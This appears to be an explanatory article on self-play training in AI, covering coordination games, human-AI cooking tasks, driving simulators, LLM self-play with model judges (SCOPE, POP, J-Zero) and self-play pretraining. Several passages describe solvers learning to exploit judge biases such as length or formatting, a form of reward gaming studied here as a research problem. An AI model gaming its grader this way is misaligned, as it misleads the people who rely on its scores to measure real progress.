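A program that practises with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and earns the full point every time. A second program, from a separate training run, might settle on the seventh. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so two such programs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Both would have earned 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever, the only one that separately trained programs can single out. Programs trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because two copies can always earn slightly more by both pulling one of the other nine.

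Similar private conventions appear in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. Copies of an agent that share this convention can reach superhuman scores, but a person who hears "blue" will think the hint is about blue cards.

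### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, shuffles the labels before each practice game, separately for each player. It looks for the policy that will

maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, J is their average score, and Φ is the set of symmetries, meaning relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, Φ contains every reordering of the nine equal levers. A policy that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11 in training as well. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so players who both choose it score 0.9. Other-play would choose it even if the reward were only 0.12.

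Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. A code that depends on the word "blue" fails in four out of five games during other-play training, because the partner sees a different colour. Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners. In preliminary tests, the other-play agents also scored higher with people.

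The team also proves that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer working separately can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the players share no labels, but people usually share some. Someone meeting a friend in New York without an agreed place will probably try a famous landmark. Given ten real levers in a row, many people would pull the leftmost one. Other-play ignores such clues by design. It also needs someone to list the symmetries, which is easy for playing cards and much harder for a kitchen.

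### Cooking with people

In the video game Overcooked, two players share a cramped kitchen and score points by cooking and serving soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. The pattern was the same, but weaker, when the partners were real people. The agents trained with a human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

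An obvious fix is to train with a pool of partners, much like the pools of opponents used in competitive games. *Fictitious co-play* (FCP) first trains the pool by self-play and then trains one agent to work with all of its members. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that partners in such a pool can have different habits but still share a goal, which leaves the agent unprepared for people with other preferences. In one kitchen, onion soup takes the fewest moves, so every partner in the pool makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may collect only tomatoes, and the FCP agent then spoils the tomato soup.

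*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that searches for partners that score well with each other but badly with the conventions it has already found. In a user study on one kitchen layout, people averaged 3.25 when they played with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only method to beat that score. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The convention that plain self-play finds suited about half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered, so an agent limited to that convention would be poorly prepared for the rest.

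*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained agents in many kitchen layouts as well as with many partners. In its user study, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in random order, on two layouts. Its method did better than earlier ones, including FCP and CoMeDi. It also did better when paired with independently trained agents and with models of human play.

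Before paying for a user study, a developer can pair agents from separate training runs, as Lanctot and colleagues did with laser tag. Ten runs give 45 such pairs. If agents score much lower with these partners than with the ones they trained with, they have learned conventions specific to their own run. Steady scores are weaker evidence that the agents will work well with people, because every run may have learned the same habits. For example, ten agents that all make onion soup will cooperate perfectly with each other but fail a person who wants to use tomatoes.

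### When the rules are only a simulation

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in GigaFlow, a simulator in which the policy shares the road with copies of itself (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, which used no recordings of human drivers. GigaFlow can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

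The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks and, in simulation, averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It also beat earlier systems in scenarios recorded from real traffic, with human drivers around it, which suggests that conventions shared only among self-play agents were not a serious problem. Lanes, traffic lights and the need to avoid collisions leave fewer arbitrary choices than a game with ten identical levers.

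That last figure depends on the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a hazard found on real roads, and that hazard causes the policy to crash once every five years. The combined rate would be 1/17.5 + 1/5, or about 0.26 crashes a year, and the average gap between crashes would fall from 17.5 years to just under four. More training in the same simulator would not help. The policy also receives the positions of nearby road users as data, so its record excludes crashes that errors in a real car's sensor readings would cause.

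Errors in a simulator's rules can do more damage than gaps in them. If simulated brakes work slightly too well, a driving policy with a billion kilometres of practice will learn to follow other cars slightly too closely. A Go program can't make this kind of mistake, because it practises with the actual rules of the game.

The usual fix is *domain randomisation*, which varies details of the simulation so that a policy cannot rely on any one setting. For example, varying brake strength from car to car would teach the policy to leave a safer distance. But the method covers only the details that someone thought to vary, so a simulator that includes every degree of wet road may still leave out cargo that has fallen off a lorry.

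### When nobody can check the answer

An *open-ended task*, such as planning a holiday or writing a short story, has no fixed set of moves and no verifier for the result. Self-play on such tasks needs a judge, usually a language model, and the solver will learn whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 examples chosen to mislead them, 50 each for length, formatting and tone. For instance, a judge might prefer a long or confident answer to a better one. The researchers ran each judge with and without a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria.

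| Judge | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| RM-R1, a specialised reward model | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Random guessing would score 0.50. With 150 examples, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these judges did no better than chance without a rubric, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did clearly worse. Formatting misled it most, reducing its accuracy to 0.28. The rubric helped every judge tested, but even the best one still got about one case in six wrong. Training also pushes a solver toward answers that fool its judge, so accuracy on a fixed set of examples probably overstates how reliable the judge would be in training.

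The same researchers surveyed self-play projects and found that most are limited to tasks that a program can check. They also found that proposers without outside material write a narrow range of requests. On an estimate of the number of distinct kinds of request in a set, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 with no examples to start from, while the best method that drew on a pool of existing instructions scored 29.1.

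### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) takes its material from Wikipedia. Three copies of one model act as challenger, judge and solver. The challenger reads an article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question or a planning exercise. The judge reads the same article and writes a rubric. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs.

Suppose the article is about a bridge collapse. The rubric might require the year, the cost of repairs and the name of the engineer who had warned the city. The judge only has to check whether an answer contains these facts, which is easier than writing the answer without the article.

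An answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is 50%. A data gate rejects tasks that do not fit the article or that name things too vaguely to find. The judge tends to favour long answers, so the solver's score is multiplied by a length factor, which is 1 up to 1,024 tokens and falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048. An answer of 1,536 tokens that meets 80% of the criteria gets 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.42, while one of 1,000 tokens that meets 60% gets 0.60.

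The team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight sets of open-ended tasks. For comparison, it trained the same models on about 9,000 prompts that people had selected.

| Model | Before training | After SCOPE | After training on selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

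Without the length factor, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 32.8 by the third round, because the model shortened its reasoning to leave room for longer answers. Without the gate, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article, and the score fell to 37.4. Both failures appeared only in the third round, so a two-round trial would have missed them.

Kwan and colleagues also found that changing the size of the model that graded the answers had little effect on the results. But when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics, the average fell by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out the article's specific facts, so almost any answer on the right subject could pass. A developer with a limited budget should therefore use the strongest available model to write the rubrics and a cheaper one to apply them.

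### POP

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a method called POP. One model reads a document, writes a question and a reference answer, and then tries the question up to 32 times without the document. It rereads the document to write a rubric of at most five weighted criteria, and scores every attempt from 0 to 2 on each criterion.

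In one medical example, the rubric gave a weight of 4 to naming the right enzymes and 3 to designing a sound experiment. An answer that named some of the enzymes and described the whole experiment would get 1 and 2 out of 2 on these criteria, for a weighted average of (4 × 1 + 3 × 2)/7, or 1.43. The full score also counts the rubric's other criteria.

POP keeps only the best and worst attempts at each question, and drops pairs in which the two differ in length by more than 100 words. It then trains the model to make the best attempts more likely and the worst less likely. Using only the extremes compensates for the model's mediocre judging. Across all attempts, the model's ranking correlated only weakly (0.34) with a stronger model's. But in 85% of the pairs, the stronger model rated the attempt POP had ranked highest at least as good as the one it had ranked lowest. With rubrics written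 by medical experts, the figure was 79%.

POP's judge also scores its own work too highly. With the same rubrics, it gave an average of 1.23, while the stronger model gave 0.95. This matters little for POP, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it would matter a lot to anyone who read the rising scores as evidence of progress.

The gains were modest. Scores for the instruction-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 59.8 to 62.6 in creative writing and from 40.4 to 41.1 on health questions.

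### Training the judge as well

A frozen judge eventually stops being useful, because once every answer meets its standard, its scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones. G-Zero, another 2026 system, uses no judge. Its challenger writes hints along with its tasks, and the system uses the hints to build pairs of better and worse answers for the solver to learn from.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the challenger and the solver. A judge trained on its own verdicts would only reinforce its biases, so J-Zero labels pairs of answers according to how they were produced. In half of the pairs, it labels the solver's answer as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. For the other half, it splits a task into three to five smaller ones, has the solver do each, and combines the results. It labels the combined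 answer as better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

The judge J gives each answer *y* to a task *x* a score, and training reduces

−ln σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. If the judge scores them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, so the correction is larger.

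These labels are only assumptions, and the team checked them with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels favouring the solver over the challenger but only 21.1% of those favouring the combined answer. Training used equal numbers of each, so Claude agreed with about 55% of the first round's labels overall, barely better than chance. The labels favouring the solver became less reliable as the tasks got harder, and agreement with them fell to about 66%. Agreement with the labels favouring the combined answer passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. Starting with only the labels favouring the solver and adding the others after a few rounds looks like an easy improvement.

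J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on open-ended tests from 9.6 to 20.8 and was still improving it after ten rounds. With a frozen judge, the score levelled off after about three rounds and ended at 16.4. When J-Zero's developers reran G-Zero, it peaked at 10.9 after two rounds, but this comparison deserves some caution because they were testing a rival system.

J-Zero does not strictly use "zero data", because its judge starts as an existing reward model that had already learned from many examples of which answer is better.

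### Whether the gains depend on the judges

If the judge models used in the final tests share the training judge's biases, a solver can raise its test score without giving better answers. Suppose training makes answers longer but no better, and the test judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The trained model then wins 60% of its comparisons with the original model.

SCOPE, POP and J-Zero all used language models to score their open-ended tests. The table compares those scores with each system's results on tests that depend less on the grader's judgement. IFEval, for example, uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit.

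| System | Judge in training | Judge of open-ended tests | Gain on firmer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Frozen copy of the model | GPT-5.4-mini | 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions |
| POP | The model itself | GPT-4.1-mini | 2.0 and 4.9 points on IFEval |
| J-Zero | Reward model that keeps training | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 | 7.1 and 11.6 points on IFEval |
| G-Zero, rerun by Chu and colleagues | None | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 | 2.3 and 4.3 points on IFEval |

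These results make it unlikely that the gains come entirely from judge bias. J-Zero also raised mathematics scores by 7 to 10 points. Its largest gain on an open-ended test, from 6.2 to 28.6, came on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts its win rates for length. Chu and colleagues tested their judge on a separate benchmark for reward models, where its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. The better answer in those pairs is the plainer one, so style was misleading the judge less often.

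HealthBench, a test using health questions, offers another check because medical experts wrote its criteria, though a language model applied them. SCOPE gained 2.2 to 5.0 points on HealthBench, less than its average gain across all the open-ended tests, and POP gained 0.8 and 2.9 points.

It is less clear how much the models learned. J-Zero's large gains came from base models, which had never learned to follow instructions. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. SCOPE's models had to learn a search format, and Qwen3-8B gained 2.0 of its 5.4 points in the first round, while it was learning that format. A similar doubt applies to game training, which may partly teach models to present what they already know.

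No one has settled the question for creative writing, where results cannot be checked by a program or against a list of facts. To settle it, people would have to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 400 comparisons between answers of similar length, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a real preference of 60% would be easy to detect.

### The dispute over how far it will spread

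David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect learning from experience to spread widely. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they call for a move away from the era of human data. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, systems would rely less on fixed collections of human-labelled examples and more on data they generate by exploring. Silver and Sutton want many of the rewards to come from measurable results in the world. An AI language tutor's reward, for instance, might depend on its student's exam marks.

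Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several landmark papers in deep learning, is more doubtful about self-play. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it could produce models using computing power and no data. But he called it "too narrow", at least in its older form, in which agents compete. He thinks it develops little beyond skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

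Sutskever also thinks that current models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100 hours. On this view, adding more games would produce more specialists.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Silver and Sutton's idea of experience includes acting in the world without an opponent, while Sutskever was criticising competition between agents. He added that self-play is used in related forms, such as models debating each other and judges rewarded for finding mistakes. Proposer-solver training is another such form. Patel's question assumed that nobody had publicly made self-play work with language models, but Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL had all appeared earlier that year.

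Experiments give mixed evidence on whether competitive games build only narrow skills. SPIRAL's gains in mathematics count against Sutskever's list of skills, because poker would probably not help with algebra if it taught only strategy. Training on GlyphBench's games produced no clear gain in software repair, which is more consistent with his list.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. It determines whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. Several projects have trained language models by self-play in formal mathematics, using a proof checker as the verifier.

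Formal proof checking gives self-play a reliable way to verify results on a much wider range of problems, since mathematicians can in principle express most of their subject formally. However, it doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. A proposer could generate thousands of true statements like 4,817 + 9 = 4,826, or make a statement hard by adding pointless conditions. The proposer still needs some measure of interest to guide it, and that measure can be wrong in the same ways as any other method of evaluation. A formal statement may also fail to express what its author meant, in which case a correct proof doesn't establish the intended result.

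Crediting self-play for a system's success in mathematics requires knowing how the system was trained. A checked proof is equally valid whether the prover learned from textbooks, from human solutions or from playing against itself.

### Pretraining without human data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how broadly a model can learn from self-play. The system started with two networks whose weights were random, whereas almost every other language-model system described so far started from a model trained on a vast amount of human text. The first network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can express any computation. Running each program produces a string of bytes, and the second network, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte.

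The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Difficulty alone won't do, because a stream of random bytes is as hard to predict as anything can be and teaches nothing. The team therefore compares two directions. One is *d*, the way the learner's weights have moved over the second half of training so far, with an adjustment for the size of each weight's usual steps. The other is *g*, the gradient, which shows how the new bytes would change those weights. The reward is:

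|g · d|

For a learner with only two weights and d = (3, 0), a program whose bytes give g = (2, 0) earns 6, because it builds on what the learner has been learning. Random bytes might give g = (0, 5), which earns nothing, and bytes the learner already predicts perfectly give g = (0, 0), which also earns nothing.

The generator produced recognisable mathematics, including a program for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds of training. When the team drew programs at random instead, they found no Fibonacci program in 164 million attempts and estimated that finding one would take more than 53,000 rounds.

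The researchers then tested the learner on real data that neither network had trained on, including English text, computer code, images, speech and melodies. Its predictions improved steadily with the computing power C spent on self-play, roughly following

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, and E is a floor that no amount of self-play removes. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computing power would remove about a fifth of the error above the floor. The measured rates were comparable to those for training directly on each kind of data, except for DNA. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input.

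This experiment is better evidence of breadth than any result from games, because the same networks improved at predicting text, pictures and sound. It doesn't refute Sutskever's complaint about competing agents, because the generator here succeeds when the learner makes progress, which makes the two more like a teacher and a pupil than opponents. The experiment fits Silver and Sutton's expectations better, although the experience comes from running programs rather than acting in the world.

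Training on another kind of synthetic data, sentences from artificial grammars, gave stronger results than self-play on text and code, but self-play was well ahead on images, music and speech. The team also used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data influenced the training.

The networks were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues at the size of a useful model. A network can learn about repetition, counting and nested structure from programs alone, but however large it is, it cannot learn facts such as the capital of Peru that way. Cowsik and colleagues therefore see their method as a possible complement to training on natural data. They think self-play may also be useful when it starts from a model already trained on such data, but they consider it most urgent to find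 out whether the results hold in larger models.
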